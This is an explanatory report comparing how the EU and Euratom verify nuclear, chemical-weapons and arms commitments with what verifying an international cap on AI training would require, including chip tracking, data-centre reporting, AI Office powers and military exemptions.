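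The Commission still ran the defence for everyone, and the four states had to supply the facts about their own loans to Airbus. The United States eventually won, and in October 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed it to impose penalties worth up to about $7.5 billion a year on European goods. The resulting tariffs hit French wine, Spanish olives and Italian Parmesan, although Italy had not been a defendant. The two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021.

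Penalties of this kind make the Union a more reliable partner than the text of an agreement might suggest, because they give producers in one member state a reason to complain to their government about another state's conduct. Cheese makers in Parma, for example, have a reason to complain to Rome about subsidies in Toulouse. The penalties work only where the partner has a benefit to withhold. An AI treaty could create such a benefit by linking safety duties to trade or to access to advanced chips, but neither the AI convention nor the summit declarations do so.

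Naming everyone worked because the United States had the resources for a 15-year case. Other treaties settle responsibility in advance. Under the Paris Agreement, the Union and its member states can set a joint target, but they must tell the other parties how much each will contribute. If they miss the joint target, each member state is responsible for its own share, individually and together with the Union.

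An AI treaty could copy a rule for investors from the EU's trade agreement with Canada. A Canadian investor who wants to bring a claim first asks the Union whether it or a member state will be the defendant. If the Union does not answer within 50 days, a member state must defend a case that is only about its own measures, and the Union must defend any case that involves an EU measure. Under a similar rule, a government that found unlabelled chatbots coming from Denmark would know within two months whether to address its complaint to Denmark or to the Union.

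## How have nuclear and arms agreements been verified across the EU?

Since 1960, European Commission inspectors have visited nuclear plants to check that civil uranium and plutonium stay in civil use. This is the only field in which a European body itself verifies an international security commitment that Europeans have made. The member states, but not the EU itself, are parties to the treaties on chemical weapons and the arms trade. Europeans helped negotiate the inspection terms of the Iran nuclear deal, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out the inspections.

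### Inspectors with a treaty of their own

Six countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. It now shares its members and institutions with the EU, but it has its own treaty and legal personality and can join international agreements separately. Its checks on nuclear material, known as safeguards, began largely for commercial reasons, as Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The United States, the world's largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, insisted that its exports stay traceable and in civilian use. Some governments also hoped that European inspectors would keep West Germany from building a nuclear bomb.

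Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation in the EU must describe it to the Commission and keep records of the nuclear material there. Operators owe these duties directly to the Commission, not through their governments. A regulation in force since July 2025 extended the reporting duties to more operators, including those that dispose of nuclear waste or dismantle old plants. The Commission adopted it after the Council approved the draft (European Commission, 2025). The European Parliament had no vote.

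Euratom inspectors have unusually wide rights. They "at all times have access to all places and data", and to everyone whose job involves the nuclear material, as far as their task requires. The Commission has to consult a government only before each inspector's first assignment in its country. National officials may accompany the inspector but may not cause delays. If anyone opposes an inspection, Article 81 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order to carry it out, and the President must decide within three days.

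The Commission can also punish operators. It can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits, put the company under outside administration for up to four months or take the nuclear material away. Mildenstein lists eight cases between 1990 and 2006, seven of which ended with a warning. In the other, in 1990, the Commission put the German fuel manufacturer Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration, and the company sued and lost.

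The Commission has two nuclear inspection units in Luxembourg. One has around 40 staff and covers the plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it, in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden, according to a job advertisement (European Commission, 2026). The other has 40 staff and covers several hundred reactors, waste stores and research centres, according to a second notice (European Commission, 2026). Both units train recruits who have no nuclear background. Together they have about twice as many people as the AI Office's safety unit.

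Operators know about most inspections in advance. During the pandemic, the Commission made 82 inspections with less than 48 hours' notice or none in 2020, and 62 in 2021. For scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which applies safeguards worldwide, carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025).

### How to count plutonium

An inspector's basic tool is a sum. For each section of a plant, the operator records the opening stock, adds what came in and subtracts what went out:

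material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, so a 3 kg discrepancy in one year would not cause the most serious concern, but the inspectors would want an explanation.

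The method is weakest at the largest plants. The reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium in a typical year, and a measurement error of half a percent would be 50 kg, enough for about six bombs by the IAEA's measure. The Commission therefore has its own laboratory on the site, which has made independent measurements for 25 years, as Euratom (2025) told the IAEA's annual conference. Inspectors also use seals and cameras so they do not have to rely on measurements alone.

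### Why the IAEA would not take Euratom's word

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 allows five countries to have nuclear weapons: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. All its other parties must accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Italy, already had Euratom inspectors and did not want a second set. At their suggestion, the treaty lets countries make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

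The group wanted the IAEA to rely on Euratom's findings. Other governments, above all the Soviet Union, saw this as allies inspecting one another. It would also have set an awkward precedent, because any other group of friendly states could have asked for the same treatment. Safeguards are meant to convince suspicious outsiders, who had no particular reason to trust Euratom's reports on its own members' plants.

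The compromise became the agreement known by its IAEA document number, INFCIRC/193. Seven states without nuclear weapons, Euratom and the IAEA adopted it on 5 April 1973, and it took effect on 21 February 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*. The IAEA must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's system is, but must also make independent measurements and observations. A protocol divides the routine work between the Commission and the IAEA. The Commission collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and reports changes in stocks to the IAEA every month. IAEA inspectors time their visits to coincide with the Commission's and, where they can, reach their conclusions by observing the Commission's inspectors.

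In practice, monitoring Euratom's inspections was expensive. At plants that handled less sensitive uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to observe Euratom's work. At the plutonium and enrichment plants, the two bodies formed joint teams. These were meant to save effort but led to systematic duplication, according to Mildenstein.

In April 1992 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, and the EU's energy commissioner agreed on a New Partnership Approach, with the motto "one job, one person". An inspector from one body would do each task, with spot checks on quality. The two bodies would also share laboratories and equipment, and replace people with instruments where possible. Each body still had to reach its own conclusion about whether any nuclear material was missing.

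The division of labour between the IAEA and Euratom still causes friction. The IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice of some random inspections. Euratom must take part in these, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. Some have suggested that the IAEA could do certain jobs without Euratom present. Mildenstein, who works for the institution that would lose the role, considers this legally doubtful.

If nuclear material is missing and nobody can explain why, the IAEA can call on both Euratom and the state concerned to act. The IAEA's governing board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. No court can hear a dispute between the IAEA and a European government, so the safeguards agreement provides for an arbitration panel, which nobody has used.

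### France's separate agreement

The NPT does not require France to accept any IAEA inspections, because it is one of the five recognised nuclear powers. In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, Japan and the Community's non-nuclear states objected to inspections that would apply only to countries without nuclear weapons, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America*. They feared, among other things, that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors. The United States responded by offering to open its own civil plants to inspection, and Britain and France later made similar offers.

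France signed a safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in 1978, fourteen years before it joined the NPT. The agreement is a voluntary offer, so France decides which civil facilities the IAEA may choose from. The Commission doesn't depend on such an offer, because the Euratom Treaty covers all civil nuclear material in France and treats nuclear-armed states the same as others. The Commission carries out far more inspections in France than the IAEA does, according to *Inspections*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur.

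Under the Euratom Treaty, inspectors may not follow material that a state is processing for military needs or keeps in a military establishment. In 2005, in a case about an old British naval research reactor, the Court of Justice held that the whole treaty does not apply to military uses. France's weapons plutonium therefore falls outside both systems. To check France's civil plutonium, a country such as Canada relies mostly on inspectors from the Commission, an arrangement that other governments had refused to accept for Germany and Italy.

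### Five and a half years for the additional protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites it had declared. Even accurate accounts for those sites could not show what was happening elsewhere. Euratom's system had the same weakness, since its inspectors did not routinely look for undeclared activities, for example by taking environmental samples.

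The IAEA responded with a model "additional protocol", which its board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare far more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, trade in specialised equipment and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site, sometimes at less than two hours' notice, and choose where to sample for traces of hidden work.

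The EU's 15 member states and Euratom signed their three protocols on 22 September 1998: one for the 13 states without nuclear weapons and one each for France and the United Kingdom. All three took effect on 30 April 2004, five years and seven months later.

The division of powers caused much of the wait. Euratom is responsible for nuclear material, but the protocols also covered activities that may involve none, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges or studying reprocessing on a computer. These activities lay outside Euratom's powers, so the states had to commit themselves as well. Each government then had to complete its own ratification and, where necessary, pass a law requiring companies to report to it and admit foreign inspectors. The protocols took effect in any of the 15 states only after all of them had notified the IAEA and the Commission had added Euratom's own notification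 (IAEA, 2004).

Ten more countries joined the Union the next day. Seven of them had already brought their own additional protocols into force, including Hungary and Poland in 2000. The comparison with the existing members is a little unfair, because most of the newcomers had small nuclear industries and none had to divide the work with Euratom. But dividing the work slows mixed agreements, and the Union had meanwhile been urging other countries to accept the protocol. The newcomers then joined the European agreement one by one, Estonia in 2005 and the Czech Republic in 2009, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

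The text for the 13 states divided the declarations along the same lines:

| Who reports to the IAEA | On what |
|---|---|
| Each state | Research without nuclear material, trade in specialised equipment, ten-year plans |
| Euratom | Uranium mines, raw uranium and thorium, material exempt from safeguards |
| Both | Buildings on nuclear sites, some kinds of waste, answers to follow-up questions |

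States that found their share too burdensome could delegate some of the reporting to the Commission through a side letter, and several did, while remaining legally responsible for it. An AI agreement could copy this sensible arrangement without any transfer of powers.

Euratom still tells the IAEA's members that it has exclusive competence for safeguards. That is fair for nuclear material accounting, but Mildenstein describes Euratom's role under the additional protocol as little more than that of an information broker between the states and the IAEA.

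The two systems can also cover each other's gaps. IAEA inspectors using their wider access in one member state found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had written it off as used up, thrown away or moved to waste, but it was still on the site, poorly stored. The IAEA had no power to penalise the company and took no enforcement measures. The Commission, whose own inspectors might never have found the material, used the finding to issue a formal warning under its own treaty in June 2021.

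### Chemical weapons: 27 hosts and a sponsor

Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. All 27 member states are parties, but the Union is not. Each government has a national authority that sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague and escorts its inspectors through chemical plants. Belgium and Germany also have to account for First World War shells, which farmers and builders still dig up.

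Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another country if it suspects a breach. The suspected government cannot refuse, but it can cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No government used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years. Openly accusing another country is politically risky, and the inspectors might find nothing.

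The EU has given the OPCW money since 2004 for training, laboratories and help to countries that lack a working national authority. It also supplied armoured vehicles during the removal of Syria's chemical weapons in 2013. The EU controls exports of chemicals that could be used in weapons, because export control is part of trade policy. Since 2018 it has had a sanctions list for people involved in chemical attacks, and the Council added Russian officers to it after the poisoning in Salisbury, England.

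None of this makes the Union responsible for complying with the convention. If Belgium obstructed an inspection, the OPCW would take it up with Belgium, and the Commission would not be involved. Unlike Euratom's arrangement, this one covers military sites, which is a major advantage. States control their own armies and can promise access to them, so OPCW inspectors can enter a French military base that would be closed to Commission inspectors.

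### The Arms Trade Treaty: permission from Brussels

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires governments to assess whether the weapons they export might contribute to war crimes or terrorism, among other harms, and to refuse the sale if the risk is too great. The Union wanted to join, but the negotiators opened the treaty only to states.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers rifles and pistols as well as tanks, and the Union already had rules on the export of civilian firearms. Part of the treaty therefore concerned trade, on which member states may not make commitments alone. In May 2013 the Council authorised them to sign the treaty "in the interests of" the Union, and in March 2014, after the Parliament had consented, it authorised them to ratify. The Council had used much the same method in 2003 and 2008 for a 1996 Hague convention on parental responsibility and the protection of children.

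On 2 April 2014, 17 member states ratified the Arms Trade Treaty together in New York. The treaty needed only 50 ratifications worldwide, so slower governments did not delay it, and it took effect that December. Cyprus was the last member state to ratify, in 2016.

The Arms Trade Treaty gives no one the right to carry out inspections. Each party reports every year on its exports and imports of major weapons, and may leave out whatever it considers commercially sensitive or a matter of national security. Outsiders can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and sometimes find discrepancies. EU governments also follow common criteria for arms exports and tell each other about licences they refuse, but each still decides on its own sales. If Italy approved a doubtful shipment of armoured vehicles, other parties could complain only to Italy. The Commission could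 step in only if the sale also broke EU law.

### Iran: three capitals and a High Representative

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, in exchange for relief from sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all EU members at the time, opened talks with Tehran in 2003, and the EU's High Representative for foreign policy joined them in 2004. China, Russia and the United States joined later. The deal was political, and nobody signed it as a treaty.

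Three member states and the High Representative negotiated for Europe in the Iran nuclear talks. The other 25 member states had no seat, but the deal depended on them because the EU had its own sanctions on Iran, and all 28 governments had to agree in the Council to lift them. The EU did so in January 2016.

The IAEA carried out the inspections under the Iran nuclear deal. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to find a solution. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had seven days to decide, by at least five votes, what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The EU's High Representative had one of the eight votes, which was exactly enough, with those of the three European states and the United States, to outvote China, Russia and Iran. The Union has not had its own vote on whether inspectors get in under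 any of the other arrangements.

The Union's role was smaller when the Iran nuclear deal broke down. The United States left in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and most large European companies stopped trading with Iran for fear of American penalties. France, Germany and the United Kingdom created a company called INSTEX to handle payments, but it completed only one transaction. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. The Security Council's resolution on the deal allowed any participating state to bring back UN sanctions, but the Union could not do so because it is not a state. The three European governments triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

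In remarks published in September 2025, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the June attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had led to a complete suspension of inspections (IAEA, 2025). In November inspectors were back at many undamaged sites, but they still could not visit the sites that had been attacked or check the enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). War returned in 2026, and in June Grossi told the IAEA's board that it had harmed the safeguards system itself (IAEA, 2026).

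The EU still takes a common position on Iran's safeguards agreement. Nine other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, supported the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) at the September 2026 meeting of the IAEA Board of Governors. At the same meeting, Iran's ambassador aligned himself with a joint statement that Russia delivered (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

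### The four arrangements compared

| Agreement | Who signs for Europe | Who inspects | Who may refuse entry | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Euratom and the 26 states without nuclear weapons; Euratom and France in a separate agreement | The Commission and the IAEA | Nobody at civil sites that the agreements cover; military material is exempt | The operator answers to the Commission; Euratom and the state answer to the IAEA |
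| Chemical Weapons Convention | Each member state | The OPCW, with national escorts | Nobody, though a state may shield unrelated secrets | The state |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Each member state, with the Council's permission | Nobody | The question does not arise | The state |
| Iran nuclear deal | Nobody signed; three states and the High Representative took part | The IAEA, in Iran | Iran could hold out for up to 24 days | Iran, through the return of sanctions |

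The Commission can compel access to a plant only where the member states gave it that right in a founding treaty, and no outsider regularly inspects military sites in the EU without the states' agreement. A partner that wants access to both kinds of site has to deal with both the Commission and the member states.

### How far the nuclear model fits AI

People who propose limits on AI development often cite nuclear safeguards as a model. The comparison is weaker for Europe than it looks, for reasons as much legal as technical, although Euratom shows that member states can accept European Commission inspectors in a sensitive industry.

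Euratom's inspectors get their powers from a founding treaty that every member state ratified and that the member states can change only unanimously. The treaty also makes the Community the formal owner of civil enriched uranium and plutonium, which companies have the right to use. The EU has no comparable ownership of Europe's AI models, and the AI Office works under an ordinary regulation that the Parliament and the Council can amend by majority, as they did in July 2026.

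The Commission has long searched company offices in cartel cases under an ordinary regulation, so EU legislators could probably give it similar rights over commercial developers' data centres. They could not extend those rights to the intelligence services, because national security is reserved to the member states.

The military exemption is a harder problem for AI than for nuclear safeguards. The nuclear exemption affects only France, the one member state with nuclear weapons, while all 27 member states have armed forces that may use AI. The boundary is also easier to police for uranium, because someone has to record when a kilogram leaves a power station for a weapons plant, whereas a ministry of defence and a hospital can use the same AI model at the same time.

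The accounting fails for the same reason. Stealing plutonium from La Hague leaves less plutonium there, while copying an AI model leaves the original untouched, so the records still match. The equipment is easier to count than the model, because advanced chips are physical objects and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But chips have many lawful uses, whereas there are very few reasons to have 8 kg of separated plutonium. Inspectors who found 10,000 chips would still need to know what the chips had been used for.

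Europe could more easily borrow the relationship between the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates. The IAEA made its own measurements, used Euratom's staff and records where it could, and drew its own conclusions, so it did not have to either trust Euratom or repeat all its work. An international body on AI could work with the AI Office in the same way. American or Chinese officials would have little reason to accept the Commission's word about a French developer, but they might accept the Commission's data if they could test some of it themselves.

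The lesson from Iraq applies even more strongly to AI. A developer could document every training run it declares while carrying out an undeclared one elsewhere. Inspectors looking for undeclared runs would need information about sites that no company had reported as AI facilities, some of which might belong to governments. The Commission could not promise access to such sites on its own, just as Euratom could not in 1998.

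## Could the EU verify a binding limit on AI development?

When the Council of the EU ratified the AI convention, it left open who would sign the next AI treaty. Recital 8 of its decision calls for reassessing the division of powers for each future agreement, "in light of the specific features of each such instrument". Under a limit on AI development, other governments would want to check that Europeans were complying, which is mostly not the case under the convention. The EU could perhaps sign such a limit for commercial developers by itself if a qualified majority in the Council agreed. But checking compliance requires people with a legal right to see chips, buildings and models, and EU law gives some of those rights to the Commission, some to national officials and some to nobody.

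### Limits proposed in 2026

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risk of AI destroying humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty that caps the number of operations anyone may use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips, check how they are used, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The 2025 edition envisages a delay, reached in stages, that could last decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the treaty's fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

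Campaigners want faster action. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and to halt work on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he also calls for barring companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market.

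AI companies have begun to propose limits too, though mostly looser ones. In September, Anthropic's chief executive suggested a three-step plan that ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later he called for legislation that sets speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still described a pause as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers agree on how far their systems may surpass human abilities, with limits that could loosen as safeguards improve, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. These are plans for company pledges and national laws, and a treaty would come last, if at all.

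Governments have moved towards verification without agreeing on a limit to verify. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask UN members to consider an international institution able to "enable verification" and to call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but the text does not set those thresholds. Commission President von der Leyen signed, as did the leaders of eight EU states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. France, the United States and China did not sign. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

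France led a separate declaration in November. Finland and the Netherlands signed it with France, but the EU was not among the first signatories, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration's first commitment is a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with published results that can be compared across countries. Such results would help an inspector, but the commitment falls far short of a cap on training.

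### What inspectors would have to see

Researchers began working out how to verify a limit on AI development before any government wanted one. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Wasil, Reed and colleagues, sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the country being monitored. Satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers need none. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need that country's permission, and some methods need chips that can report their own location or activity.

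*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The redundancy is meant to ensure that a government that tampered with the chips would still have to silence its engineers. Several technical problems need much more research before anyone could trust the whole system. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They assume that states will go to great lengths to cheat, but still conclude that inspectors could verify many possible agreements without speculative new technology.

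In outline, verifying a cap on training would start with chip makers reporting each sale and data centres declaring which chips they hold. Inspectors would visit to count the chips and compare the totals with these records, much as nuclear inspectors check uranium stocks against accounting records. They would then have to find out what the chips were computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a design in which the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. The developer hands over its training record, and inspectors re-run a short stretch to see whether it reproduces the snapshot. Finally, inspectors would test the finished model and investigate further if it performed far better than its declared training would suggest.

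Amodei wants evaluators to work inside each company with the same access as an employee, as supervisors already do in some banks. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have companies log all their computing so that auditors could see how much of it goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the computing then serves customers. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with 200,000 chips, that would be 12,000 chips, more than enough for a large training run.

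### Which of these powers exist in Europe

European authorities already hold parts of such a system, mostly for other purposes.

| What inspectors need | Closest power in EU or national law | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of chips | Export licences for dual-use goods | National licensing authorities, using a common EU list | Chips that arrive in the Union or move around inside it |
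| Declarations by data centres | Annual energy reports | National governments and the Commission | What the chips compute; defence sites |
| Entry to a site | Search warrants; market inspections of products | National police and regulators | Training that breaks no law |
| Checks on training runs | Notification and documents under the AI Act | The AI Office | Models that nobody sells in the Union |
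| Tests of models | Evaluations under the AI Act | The AI Office | Military and intelligence models |
| Access to military computing | Command of the armed forces | Each member state | Any right for outsiders |

No EU law requires anyone to keep a register of the AI chips already in Europe. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export any item on a common list of dual-use goods, and the Union added advanced computing chips to that list in November 2025. Exporters must keep records for at least five years. But these controls apply to goods leaving the EU, so a German company can send 5,000 listed chips to Poland without a licence. When servers arrive from Taiwan, customs officers record a tariff code and a price, which are poor indicators of what the chips inside can do.

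The Union is better placed at the start of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines were already on the common list when the Netherlands' own controls took effect on 1 September 2023. The Dutch controls first covered the more advanced models of an older type of machine. The government extended them to more machines in 2024 and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The Netherlands could act alone because Article 9 of the regulation lets a state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Other states may then apply the Dutch list to their own exports but do not have to.

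Verifying a treaty that tracked chip factories would require the Dutch government's export licence files, which cover the chipmaking machines licensed for export to Asia. The government has no such files for the machines ASML delivered to Intel's plant in Leixlip, near Dublin, because deliveries within the EU need no licence. ASML knows about those machines because its engineers service them.

Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364, operators must report every year on any data centre whose computers have an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. They give its location, owner, floor area and consumption of electricity and water. The Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes totals. The Commission designed the scheme to save energy, so the reports do not list AI chips or show whether a site trains AI models or does other work, such as streaming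 films. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

The Union knows much more about some sites because it owns them. JUPITER, a supercomputer in the German town of Jülich with about 24,000 AI chips, belongs to a joint undertaking of the Union and European states. Its managers know which projects get time on the machine.

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model, using its source code if necessary, but the AI Act gives it no right to enter a developer's data centre. Since the 2026 amendments, it has also had the powers of a market surveillance authority over some AI systems. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, those powers include unannounced inspections, but they concern products that may break the rules, so they don't cover a model that is still unfinished and not yet a product.

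National police can enter almost anywhere, usually with a judge's warrant, if they suspect a crime. Training a large model is not a crime under EU law, and a treaty would not make it one. The Union or the member states would first have to pass a law that bans training above the limit and sets a criminal penalty.

In cartel cases, the Commission and national police can share the work of inspection. Commission officials may search a company's offices, seal rooms and copy files. If the company resists, the member state must help, using its police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary, but may not question whether it is needed. In 2008, the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because someone had broken a Commission seal overnight.

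Most of the largest training runs take place in the United States and China, where European officials have no right to enter training sites. The AI Act still lets the AI Office examine a model that OpenAI or Alibaba sells in Europe, so the Union can test many foreign models without seeing where developers trained them. If a European project is secret, the Union may be unable to examine the model or inspect the site.

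### What a state may keep to itself

Article 346 TFEU lets a member state take its own measures on arms and withhold security information. The first power applies only to products on a list the Council drew up in 1958, which includes tanks, warships and military electronic equipment. The second covers any information whose disclosure the state considers contrary to its essential security interests. This could include the number of chips in a French defence laboratory or the identity of a Polish ministry's cloud provider.

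That wording leaves a lot to the government, but the Court of Justice does not accept every claim. In 2009 it ruled against Finland, Germany and four other states that had refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment. They argued, among other things, that the paperwork would reveal secrets. The Court held that a state must prove it needs the exception, and noted that the officials who handle customs files are bound to secrecy. Austria lost a similar case in 2018, after giving a passport-printing contract to one company without a public tender. It could not show that a tender with strict secrecy rules would have endangered its security.

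A government therefore could not use Article 346 to withhold every data-centre report in the country. It would have a good case for withholding reports on a military site, and an arguable one for a commercial site where the armed forces rent space. If the Commission or another member state thinks a government is misusing the exception, Article 348 lets it go straight to the Court, which hears the case in private. An outside partner has no access to that procedure and might never learn of the dispute.

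Article 346 limits a member state's obligations to the Union, but it does not excuse anyone from a treaty with Canada or Japan, because a party cannot use its internal rules to justify breaking its commitments. If the Union alone had promised full reports on large computing sites and Italy withheld one, Italy might be acting lawfully under EU law while the Union broke its promise. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the exception into the treaty and requiring a substitute check when a state uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already takes this approach. For example, an inspector who may not see the contents of a military computer could still measure the electricity going into the building or see the chips with the screens switched off.

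### A training run of 29 days

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations without an independent safety test, and a company near Umeå in northern Sweden has installed 10,000 chips. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

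Each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. The site therefore draws 13 megawatts, 26 times the threshold for mandatory energy reporting, and the run uses about 9 gigawatt-hours.

The electricity supplier would know that something large was running, and the chip dealer would know what it had sold, but neither has a duty to tell a regulator. The energy report would come far too late. For a run in January 2027, the figures would be due by 15 May 2028, more than 15 months after the run ended, and would show electricity use for the whole year.

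The AI Office might hear much sooner. If the company plans to sell the model in the Union and knows from the start that it will pass 10^25, it has two weeks to notify, so the notification could arrive on day 14, halfway through training. If it only realises at the end, the deadline falls on day 43. If it wants the model purely for research, it does not have to notify. If the Swedish armed forces are training the model, the AI Act does not apply.

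| Who is training | Who in the EU would know | Who could enter | Who could tell a foreign inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that will sell the model | The AI Office, between day 14 and day 43 | Swedish police, if a law banned the run | The AI Office, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| A company that will keep it for research | Perhaps nobody until the energy report | Swedish police, if a law banned the run | The company, or Sweden if it found out |
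| The Swedish armed forces | The Swedish government | Whoever the government admits | The Swedish government, if it chose to |

Sharing information outside the EU is a separate legal step. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may pass confidential information to regulators in other countries that have made an arrangement to protect it. A new international inspectorate would not be a national regulator, so the treaty would need a clause allowing the AI Office to share such information with it. Without one, a Commission official who knew about the Umeå run on day 14 might break EU law by telling the inspectors.

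The military row is the emptiest, and it already covers real systems. In 2024 France's defence ministry ordered a classified AI supercomputer called Asgard, which it keeps off the internet. A developer can also fall under more than one row if it uses the same chips to serve banks and a ministry at different times. The AI Act excludes only what serves military or security purposes exclusively. Foreign inspectors would have to ask the ministry when the chips were being used for its work.

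### If dangerous models need fewer operations

A cap on operations assumes that training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 weaken that assumption. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates of the operations used had typically been too high. Within a day an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting computation (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*).

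The replies disputed how bad the news was. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" may not include the company's strongest models, which may have used more computation. He guessed that repeating one of them with the latest methods might still take about 10^26 operations. The company near Umeå would need about 290 days for that, so a cap at 10^25 would still catch it. Another user thought the news mainly meant that secret projects are easier than treaty designers had supposed, and that a pause could not last as long.

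How long a cap stays useful depends on how fast the requirement falls. An influential 2024 estimate was that developers needed about a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at newer models and included the later stages of training, and found a fall of between 16 and 60 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settles on several times a year, possibly ten or more. The estimates lead to very different inspections one year after a treaty sets its cap at 10^25:

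| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days | 3,300 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2 days | 625 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 12 hours | 170 |

On the highest estimate, the 170 chips would draw about 220 kilowatts, less than half the level at which a data centre must report its energy use. They would fit in a few dozen cabinets in a warehouse. Such high rates probably won't hold for every ability, and catching up with last year's model is easier than building the next one. But if last year's model was already dangerous, inspectors would have to look for sites this small.

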